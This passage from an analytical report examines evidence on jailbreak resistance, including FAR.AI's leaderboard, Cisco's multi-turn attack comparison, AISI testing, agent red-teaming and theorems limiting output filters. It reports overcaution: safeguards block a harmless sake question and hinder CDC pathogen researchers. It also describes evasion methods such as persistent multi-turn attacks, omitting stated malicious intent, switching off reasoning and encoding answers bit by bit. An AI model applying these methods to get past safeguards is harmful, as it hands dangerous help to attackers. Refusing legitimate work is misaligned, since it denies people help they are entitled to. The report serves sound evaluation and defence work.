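The counts cover attacks that were universal in at least one domain, so they include many variations on the same idea. FAR.AI also tested the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak on either.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result for Grok 4.5. It states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. But $58 is the average cost of developing an attack that was universal in at least one domain, and neither batch contained a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

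The two systems without universal jailbreaks have different defences. When FAR.AI sent the harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 without any jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked all of them before the model could answer. OpenAI's service blocked most of the biological and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol in this way, but fewer than 3 per cent of the chemical ones, so the model itself usually had to refuse those.

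Safeguards strict enough to earn a perfect score may also flag harmless requests. Timm and colleagues did not measure these false positives because they sent only harmful requests. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, gave an example in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. When he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated this as a question about biology and passed him to another model.

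FAR.AI also sent GPT-5.6 Sol each request ten times without a jailbreak. According to the automatic grader, the model answered one of the 72 cyber requests at least once. The grader may have been wrong, but if it was right, GPT-5.6 Sol does not always refuse, even though FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published Version 1.0 of its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* along with the results. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed techniques should reliably obtain usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues base it on defences that several developers already use and have described publicly. They contrast it with a full safety case, which would need detailed modelling of the risks and much more stringent testing.

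The standard is most useful when a system fails it. Hundreds of universal jailbreaks are strong evidence that an attacker could get past Grok 4.5's safeguards in July 2026 with techniques that other developers had learned to block. A developer could not reasonably base a safety case on those safeguards without changing them. Passing is much weaker evidence of security, and Timm and colleagues say that it does not guarantee a secure model.

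A shared test is still valuable because, as GovAI points out, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. But this test may become less informative with use. FAR.AI offers developers the unredacted version so that they can fix the weaknesses, and a developer could train its safeguards on those exact attacks. If the safeguards then blocked those attacks, that would be weaker evidence that they would block new ones.

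FAR.AI also has working relationships with companies it ranks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI tests models for developers before release. This doesn't show that the ranking is biased, but a reviewer relying on it would want to know which developers FAR.AI has done this for.

### Jailbreaks that the grader could have missed

How much a count of zero shows depends on how often the test misses real jailbreaks. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that the automatic grader had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless responses as successes.

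That second figure is high for a test with a 75 per cent threshold. If the grader missed successes at that rate on all requests, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 would score about 55 on average, barely above the 54 it needed. The grader missed a third of the real successes in biology, and at that rate the same jailbreak would score about 48 on average and usually fall below the threshold.

The grader's miss rate probably varies between attacks. FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an older system, Grok 4.3, which would be very unlikely if the grader overlooked a third of the answers from every attack. It presumably misses thorough answers less often than partial ones. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted, but argue that the ranking holds because the error rates were similar across models.

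However, the staff could compare the rate at which the grader missed successes only for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hand-checked sample also included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but after a second review the staff concluded that none of them was a real success. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate how often the grader would miss a success on an Anthropic or OpenAI system.

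### The rule of three

Suppose that the grader made no mistakes. How much would a run of failed attacks then show? Let p be the probability that an attack turns out to be a universal jailbreak, and suppose that the attacks are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the others. The probability that n attacks all fail is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

As p rises, a run without any success becomes less likely. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, set this probability to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

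n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would produce no successes.

FAR.AI doesn't publish this bound for its attacks, but it follows from the counts. The last column of the table shows how many of 1,000 new attacks, drawn in the same way, would be expected to succeed if the true rate equaled the bound.

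| Independent attacks without success | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 further attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (expert-guided batch) | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 (random batch) | 0.3% | 95% |
| 1,500 (both batches) | 0.2% | 86% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The 0.2 per cent bound holds only for attacks drawn in the same mixture, with two random attacks for every expert-guided one. The bound is 0.3 per cent for random attacks alone and 0.6 per cent for expert-guided attacks alone.

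FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so even the 0.3 per cent bound for random attacks leaves room for more than 300,000 jailbreaks. The test is therefore compatible with Claude Fable 5 having no universal jailbreaks or hundreds of thousands, many of them near-copies of one another.

### What the $14,200 estimate means

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI divided the cost of its random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The results, $58 and $278, are averages, so the first jailbreak may have cost more or less. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives a total search cost of about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

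FAR.AI could not do this division for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had found nothing to divide by. Timm and colleagues use the rule of three instead. An attacker who tests one attack after another can expect to spend the cost of testing one attack divided by the share of attacks that work. If that share is at most 3/n, the expected cost is at least

(cost of testing one attack) × n/3

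The $14,200 is a statistical estimate from this calculation, and it already includes the division by three. FAR.AI did not spend that amount on either system.

Timm and colleagues say they are 95 per cent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Their calculation supports a weaker conclusion, because it puts this lower limit on the average cost, and some attackers would succeed for less. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed before spending $1,500.

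The same figure, $14,200, appears for every combination of system and domain in which FAR.AI found no jailbreaks, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One would expect the figures to differ, because the formula depends on each developer's price per query. It seems safer to read $14,200 as roughly the most that a test of this size could establish than as a measure of any one system's strength.

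The estimates for the weaker systems also depend on the method. The announcement gives $24 as the cost of a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and runs enough tests to be confident that it works reliably, and that attacker would pay $206. The ranking of the four systems stays the same under all the settings they tried, so it is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

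These amounts cover only the fees for using the models, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the attacker's time and the cost of replacing any accounts the developer bans. Gleave thinks bans currently add little, because resellers sell replacement accounts cheaply. To use the estimate in a cost claim like the ones in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a developer would have to add the missing costs and say which attackers the claim covers.

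### Why testing cannot support "always"

However many attacks fail, the test supports only a claim about how often attacks succeed, and the upper bound on that rate stays above zero. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds, a tester needs about three million independent attacks without a success, 2,000 times as many as FAR.AI tried on each system.

Engineers of safety-critical software ran into this limit decades ago. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) concluded that testing could not establish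 such low rates in practice, as did Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for some time without failing, should give it only about even odds of running that long again without a failure. For FAR.AI's test, this means about a 50 per cent chance that another 1,500 attacks drawn in the same way would all fail too.

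A developer can start from a more favourable opinion if it has other evidence, such as the record of earlier versions or an understanding of how its filters work. The safety case then relies on that evidence as well as the test, so the developer has to defend both.

### Why the attacks are not independent

The calculations so far treat each attack as an independent draw from a fixed pool. FAR.AI's attacks were not fully independent, since all 1,500 build on the same 23 core strategies. If a system resists a core strategy, it will probably resist many of the attacks built on it. In the extreme case, where attacks with the same core strategy always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 23 independent trials and the upper bound rises from 0.2 per cent to about 12 per cent. The correct bound lies between these two figures.

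Timm and colleagues correct their cost estimates for near-duplicates by comparing the attacks that succeeded. This correction cannot adjust the results for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because every attack on those models failed.

The outcomes of malicious requests are also correlated, because a universal jailbreak makes many of them succeed together. Suppose that two systems each answer one malicious request in 1,000. The first system's failures are scattered at random, so an attacker who needs 40 answers and asks for each one once has practically no chance of getting them all. The second system fails only for the one attacker in 1,000 who has a universal jailbreak, and that attacker gets all 40. Both systems have the same failure rate, but only the second gives anyone enough help to complete a project.

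The biggest difficulty is that attackers choose what to send. In FAR.AI's random batch, 6.3 per cent of attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. When one experienced person chose from the same techniques, the share rose to 77 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 1.8 to 46 per cent. A bound from randomly drawn attacks is therefore a poor guide to what an expert could do.

FAR.AI's expert found nothing on the two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either, but each attack was fixed in advance, including any follow-up message, so the expert could not adapt. Timm and colleagues left out methods that query a system repeatedly and use its responses to improve the attack, because running them across so many requests would cost too much. They add that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.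 The test therefore left out the attacks most likely to change the result for these two systems.

Testers who can choose and adapt their attacks have had more success. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading system it tested, although the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The Institute later found universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*. Gleave estimated on the podcast that breaking OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems would take a determined expert weeks of work. His estimate is compatible with FAR.AI's count of zero, and it comes closer to supporting a claim about how much effort a jailbreak takes.

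Dependence between attempts sometimes helps the defender. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for a different kind of attack, prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Against Claude Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time on one attempt and 5.5 per cent of the time within 15. If the attempts had been independent, the rate within 15 would have been about 7.2 per cent. A likely explanation is that some targets are much easier than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one add less than the formula predicts.

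In that example, making 15 attempts still raised the attackers' chances elevenfold. Persistence also seems to help attackers who want dangerous information. In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI safety risks, which it says it funds independently of the developers. The tracker's results show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

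Developers face a similar problem when they combine safeguards. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000, and the model behind it fails to refuse one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, only one harmful request in a million gets past both. But if the same attack fools both, the combined rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to aircraft software that runs several separately written programs side by side, because tests cannot confirm that such programs fail independently at the very low rates required.

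Timm and colleagues credit layered safeguards for the good results of the two stronger systems, and they are probably right that several layers are better than one. But a developer cannot simply multiply the layers' failure rates in a safety case, because the layers may fail on the same attacks. Gleave notes that monitors reading a model's internal signals take little compute, but they make the layers less independent because they rely on the same signals as the model.

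### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

FAR.AI's count of successful attacks leaves out near misses, so an attack that worked on 70 per cent of the requests in a domain counts the same as one that worked on none. But a system on which several attacks reached 70 per cent would be much more vulnerable to a slightly better attack than a system on which none worked at all.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use information of this kind to predict failures that a test has not yet produced. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every query in the test, then predict the highest probability among a much larger number of queries.

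The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for high scores and under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To make a forecast for n queries, they extend the line to S(ψ) = 1/n to find the score that about one query in n should exceed, then convert that score back into a probability.

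Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the line shows that about one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million and about one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Sending each query once would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces −ln p for the most dangerous query by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2 and then to 6.1 and 4.1. The forecast elicitation probability for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries is therefore about 1.7 per cent. An attacker who found that query and sent it 100 times would have about an 81 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer.

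The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, the share rose to 86 per cent.

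A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety case, and a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe system. The method underestimated the highest probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute, although an attacker would accept any wording that contained the information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled up to 500 full answers per query and checked them for a key term. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would pass 50 per cent.

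The total risk can also be high when no single query is likely to succeed, because small chances add up over many different queries just as they do over repeated attempts. If someone sends 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent. A developer that looked only for a reliable jailbreak would not flag any of those queries.

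In a safety case, the method could support a rate claim about far more requests than the developer can test, if the straight line continues to hold. The experiments covered sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while Jones and colleagues say deployed models receive billions of queries a day. They expect the line to extend that far but could not check this.

The method also assumes that the queries people send after release come from the same distribution as the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers draw their test queries from past usage or from a small trial release. The assumption is reasonable for accidental failures, because ordinary users are not looking for weaknesses. But as the researchers acknowledge, attackers may change their queries in response to the model's answers, and the forecasts don't account for that.

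## Single prompts and persistent attackers: Cisco's 2026 comparison of fifteen models

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again in the same conversation, using the model's last answer to choose the next message. Many widely used safety tests leave this out because they grade one answer to one prompt. In May 2026, two researchers at Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software, compared 15 models using both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker keeps trying.

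*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, which customers can use through an online service but cannot download. It reports on 30,090 single prompts (2,006 per model) and 6,986 *multi-turn* attacks, in which the attacker could adapt from one message to the next. The multi-turn attacks took place in 1,456 conversations.

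### Two rankings of the same models

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against nine of the models. Conley and Chang count Grok 4.1 Fast as two models, one for each setting. The single-turn figures for Nova Lite and Nova Micro follow from the published differences between the two tests.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |
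| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Every model failed in some conversations. The five Claude models had the most consistent results. Between 2.2 and 3.6 per cent of single prompts succeeded against them, and between 11.2 and 16.2 per cent of multi-turn attacks did. These differences are too small to rank the five, since the models faced fewer than 500 multi-turn attacks each on average.

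The models' ranking depends heavily on whether the attack is a single prompt or a multi-turn conversation. GPT-5.4 gave in to about one in 36 single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite to about one in three. In multi-turn attacks, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was three times as high. Rates also differed within a product family. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano gave in to about 12 per cent of multi-turn attacks, half the rate of the full model.

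Grok 4.1 Fast has a reasoning setting that makes it work through a problem before it answers. Switching this on cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent under otherwise identical conditions. A customer who turns reasoning off, perhaps to get faster answers, may not know that this also affects how often the model refuses.

The Amazon results suggest that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. An attacker in a conversation can open with any prompt from the single-turn test, so with the same requests, techniques and grading, extra turns should never lower the success rate. Yet attacks on all three Nova models succeeded much less often in conversation. The multi-turn attackers were probably making different requests or using methods that worked less well on these models. The same differences may explain part of the ninefold rise for GPT-5.4, so that rise is a poor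 estimate of the effect of persistence alone.

Other evidence does suggest that persistence helps attackers, though how much varies. In an earlier Cisco study of eight downloadable models, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. Conley and Chang also cite a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues, who found models 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns than after one.

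### Cisco's choice of prompts and its commercial interest

Cisco sells protection for AI systems, so it gains if customers believe that no model is safe by itself. In its summary of the study, Cisco concludes that customers need safeguards outside the model and says the findings inform products such as Cisco AI Defense. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but Cisco also chose the prompts and decided which attacks had succeeded. Conley and Chang took those decisions as given and report no error rate for them, whereas FAR.AI published one for its automatic grader.

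Cisco discloses that its researchers wanted broad coverage but also favoured prompts that tend to succeed. The rates are therefore higher than they would be for an ordinary mix of harmful requests. On single prompts, the models failed most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. An average dominated by such topics would provide little evidence for a safety case about biological weapons.

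Conley and Chang also tested the models without the content filters and other protections of a finished product, and the filters might have stopped many of the answers that counted as successes. Chang accepts that outer layers help, but says that "guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it", according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

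Some evidence suggests that finished products also fail in conversation. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained potentially dangerous answers. We can't estimate how often such attacks succeed without knowing how many attempts failed, but this account is evidence against any claim that those products always refuse.

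Cisco's test contained only attacks, so it did not measure false positives. Nova 2 Lite may have recognised harmful conversations unusually well, or it may have become unhelpful in long conversations generally. Strict safeguards can seriously disrupt legitimate work. Digital Trends also reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

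### What a refusal rate measures

OpenAI could truthfully say that GPT-5.4 resisted either 97 or 75 per cent of Cisco's attacks, but a reader would need to know the test conditions to interpret either figure.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, testers have to specify what counts as a success, how they combine repeated attempts, which harmful goals the attackers have and how common each goal is, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attackers' resources and information. Comparing two systems under different definitions is like comparing one drug's survival rate after two years with another's after three, and a larger sample would not fix the comparison.

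The mix of requests can greatly change the measured success rate. Across all 15 models, Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time when they concerned bomb threats and 61.3 per cent when they concerned murder. Each figure comes from fewer than 80 attacks, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. A tester could get almost any average between the two by changing the proportion of each kind of request, without changing the models.

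Two systems with the same average attack success rate on a single attempt can have very different rates when attackers try repeatedly. Suppose that one system always answers ten out of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 90, while another answers each of the 100 one time in ten. Both have a success rate of 10 per cent on a single attempt. If attackers try every request 20 times, the rate stays at 10 per cent for the first system and rises to about 88 per cent for the second.

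Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they sent 100 harmful requests to a model at different settings of temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. The average success rate on one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual requests changed a great deal. A test with one attempt per request could therefore miss a difference that would matter to a persistent attacker.

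Cisco's published multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations in which at least one did. Conversations contained an average of 4.8 attacks, so for GPT-5.4 the share of conversations could be as low as about a quarter if the successes were concentrated in the same conversations, or much higher if they were spread out. An attacker who needs only one answer would care more about the share of conversations.

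A usable rate claim therefore has to include the test conditions, as in "With reasoning switched on and no outside filters, Grok 4.1 Fast resisted about 57 per cent of the multi-turn attacks in Cisco's set of May 2026." This is testable, but much narrower than what most readers would understand by "the model refuses malicious requests". To use it in a safety case, the developer would have to argue that real attackers will face the same conditions, but attackers can often choose their conditions. If a developer offers a model with and without reasoning, an attacker can pick the weaker setting, so the safety case has to hold for that setting.

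To find hidden weaknesses, Conley and Chang propose reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. This rule selects eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which did best against multi-turn attacks. It misses Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate rose more than fourfold to 16.2 per cent under multi-turn attack. It seems better to judge each rate against what the safety case requires.

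### Other languages, long contexts and tasks with tools

A developer that tests its model in English conversations cannot assume that the results hold in Swahili, or when the model works as an *agent*, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Either change could raise or lower the rate.

In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), Talokar, Tarun and colleagues tested agents on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, an existing benchmark. Their automated red team divided each task into phases and adapted its messages to what the agent had just done. Other AI models judged which phases the agent had completed. Completed phases are a better measure for agents than the wording of a reply, because an agent can express reluctance and still carry out the task.

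Agents completed substantially more of the harmful tasks under this method than when they received the whole task in one prompt. The method also outperformed multi-turn methods designed for chatbots and adapted for agents. A developer that reuses its chatbot tests for an agent may therefore underestimate the risk.

Talokar and colleagues tested six non-English settings and found no consistent increase in harmful completions for languages with little training text, although earlier studies of chatbots had commonly found weaker safeguards in such languages. A developer cannot safely infer from this that language makes no difference to its own system, particularly if the system includes a filter. The AI Security Institute warns that a capable model may understand a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

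The higher success rate of multi-turn attacks can also come almost entirely from one kind of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether people can get AI agents to make payments they should not make. Across seven categories of attack at three of its difficulty levels, models made the payment in 10 of 38,204 single-turn attempts and 130 of 36,436 multi-turn attempts, a roughly fourteenfold increase in the rate. But 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes came from a single category. Without that category, there were 9 single-turn and 18 multi-turn successes, and the rate only about doubles.

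At another level, where the prompt instructed the model to use the payment tool, 51.6 per cent of the 3,408 multi-turn outcomes were payments on the first turn, so in those cases the attackers did not need to persuade the model. Since the test measures payments rather than refusals, and covers only one kind of task, its rates don't carry over to requests for dangerous information. It still shows why a developer should report results by technique. A fourteenfold increase that comes from one technique may need only one repair, while a general weakness in long conversations would be much harder to fix.

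There is less evidence about long contexts. Conley and Chang acknowledge that their prompts under-represent long tasks, tasks with tools and failures that depend on a lot of context. A model that refuses a request at the start of a conversation may treat it differently after reading hundreds of pages or working for several hours. A developer that offers those uses needs to test them separately.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

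Attackers can also adapt between conversations. They can spend weeks finding out what a safeguard blocks and then design an attack to get past it. A test that uses only attacks older than the safeguard doesn't measure this kind of adaptation.

Suppose a developer collects 100 known jailbreaks and retrains its filters until all of them fail. The resulting score of zero out of 100 shows that the retraining worked on those jailbreaks. The rule of three does not apply, because the developer adjusted the filters to fit these jailbreaks, so they are not a random sample of what attackers might send. The next attack will come from somebody who has tried the new filters and kept only what got through. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study from October 2025, argues more generally for testing defences against attackers who adapt to them.

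A developer can test whether the filters recognise attacks they were not fitted to by holding back some known attacks from the staff who build the safeguards. But the people who wrote those attacks had never seen the new filters. To get evidence about adaptive attackers, the developer has to let a red team attack the finished system and revise the attempts that fail. The result depends on the red team's time, skill and access, so a safety case has to report these along with the number of successes.

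Cisco's multi-turn test falls between the two approaches. Its attackers responded to the model's answers, but the published results cover five families of strategy that the researchers had defined. Averaged over the models, each family succeeded between 20 and 30 per cent of the time. For every family, the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Even the more resistant models were more vulnerable to some strategies than to others, so an attacker who concentrated on one model could look for the strategy that works best against it and succeed more often than the average suggests.

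### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to defeat a system when they can adapt freely. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. The government published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) the same month, and AISI's blog listed no newer edition of the report as of 26 October 2026.

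The rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours that Davies reported comes from tests of two leading systems. In both tests, experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They found one each time, but better safeguards meant that the newer system took about 40 times as much effort. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and they reliably produced prohibited information almost as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards.

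The fortyfold increase partly reflects how good the safeguards were and partly whether a working attack was already public. In the ten-minute test, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else had spent discovering it. In the seven-hour test, the experts had to develop a new jailbreak. If they had published it, the next attacker might have needed only minutes.

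Seven hours is also short compared with a serious harmful project. In the invented example based on Clymer and colleagues' model, novices spend 75 days on an attempt. An attacker who spent one working day finding a universal jailbreak, and could then use it freely, would have 74 days left, so the safeguards would reduce the uplift by less than 2 per cent. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, but even a search ten times as long would reduce the uplift by only about 13 per cent. A developer in this position would have to rely mainly on finding and blocking the jailbreak before the attacker finished.

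Progress has also been uneven across systems and types of request. Some recent systems took many hours to jailbreak, while basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on others. AISI often found it much easier to get help with harmful requests outside biology, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. So a developer cannot use a strong result on biological weapons as evidence that a system will refuse to help with cyberattacks.

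A safety case also cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with the success of attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

Expert hours may become a less useful measure of the effort needed to jailbreak a system. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, a developer making a claim about that effort would also have to estimate how many queries the search takes, what they cost and whether the developer's monitoring would detect them.

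## Whether a filter could block every harmful request: three theorems

Red teams can only sample the requests that people might send. To claim that a system refuses every harmful request, a developer would need another kind of evidence, such as a proof that its filter recognises all of them. Three theorems limit what filters and refusal training can achieve. A simpler obstacle is that the text of a request may not reveal whether it is harmful.

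### Identical requests with different purposes

In February 2026, Linder, Segal and colleagues at the AI security company Irregular published an example in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They gave three unnamed leading models two versions of a request to copy files likely to contain passwords from an organisation's cloud storage and then erase the activity logs. All three models refused when the request opened with an explicitly malicious statement of purpose, but complied when that statement was left out.

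One pair of prompts can't show how often models make this mistake. But these refusals evidently depended on the user admitting to bad intentions, which an attacker has no reason to do.

Linder and colleagues propose that developers judge a request by its technical content and ignore its stated purpose. They rate a request on how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. The cloud storage request would carry out core steps of a theft and defenders seldom need it, so it looks suspicious whatever its stated purpose, and a developer could reasonably refuse both versions.

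The text of a request doesn't always show whether the sender is malicious. A request to check a private program for common security flaws may come from the company that owns the program or from somebody planning to break into it. Suppose that 1,000 people send this request and ten of them are attackers. A filter that always blocks it stops ten attackers and 990 legitimate users. If the filter blocks it half the time at random, it stops about five attackers and 495 legitimate users. A better text classifier would not improve this ratio, because attackers and legitimate users send the same text.

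Choosing a refusal policy therefore involves deciding how much useful help to give up. Linder and colleagues note that the most restrictive of their example policies would block many legitimate requests from defenders, but they do not recommend a particular policy.

The extreme case of this trade-off is a system that refuses everything, which satisfies the always-refuses claim but is useless. A developer could instead accept only a fixed list of approved requests and answers, and in principle check every combination in advance, but the system would then work like a large lookup table. The theorems matter for systems that have to be more useful than a lookup table.

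### Judging a text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studied filters that judge what a text means or, if the text is a computer program, what the program does.

To block malicious software reliably, such a filter would have to predict the behaviour of any program. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behaviour. This is because a programmer can make the harmful part run only after some other calculation finishes, and no algorithm can always tell whether a calculation will finish.

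Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. They point to the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. For a safety case, a more important limitation is that the theorem only rules out a filter that is right about every program. A filter that blocks every program it cannot verify would let no malware through, though it would also block a lot of harmless software.

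Glukhov and colleagues proved another result that does hold for texts of limited length. It concerns filters on the model's answers and makes three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user describes.
- The filter sees only the answer and does not know which codes the user can read.
- If an answer is forbidden, a coded version of it is also forbidden to anyone who can decode it.

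Under these assumptions, the filter must forbid either every answer or none. Suppose it forbids answer A. For any other answer B, there is a code in which B stands for A, and the user may know that code, so the filter must forbid B too.

This result holds no matter how capable the filter is, and even if it blocks many harmless answers, as long as it permits some. But it assumes the filter sees only the answer. The output classifier in Clymer and colleagues' example checks the request and the answer together, so the theorem does not cover it. Such a classifier could block answers when the user has asked for a code, though with some false positives.

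The theorem also sets no limit on the attacker's effort. In the worst case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, a filter permits only two answers, and the user still extracts a forbidden text, one binary digit per request. A text of 6,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 48,000 requests. If the developer allowed 500 requests a day per account, someone using a single account would need 96 days, and the developer would have that long to notice.

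### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model itself instead of a filter around it. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the badly behaved component before anyone has prompted the model. Refusal training makes α smaller. Wolf and colleagues proved that if α is above zero and the components remain different enough, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋. The number of sentences this takes is at most about

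(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

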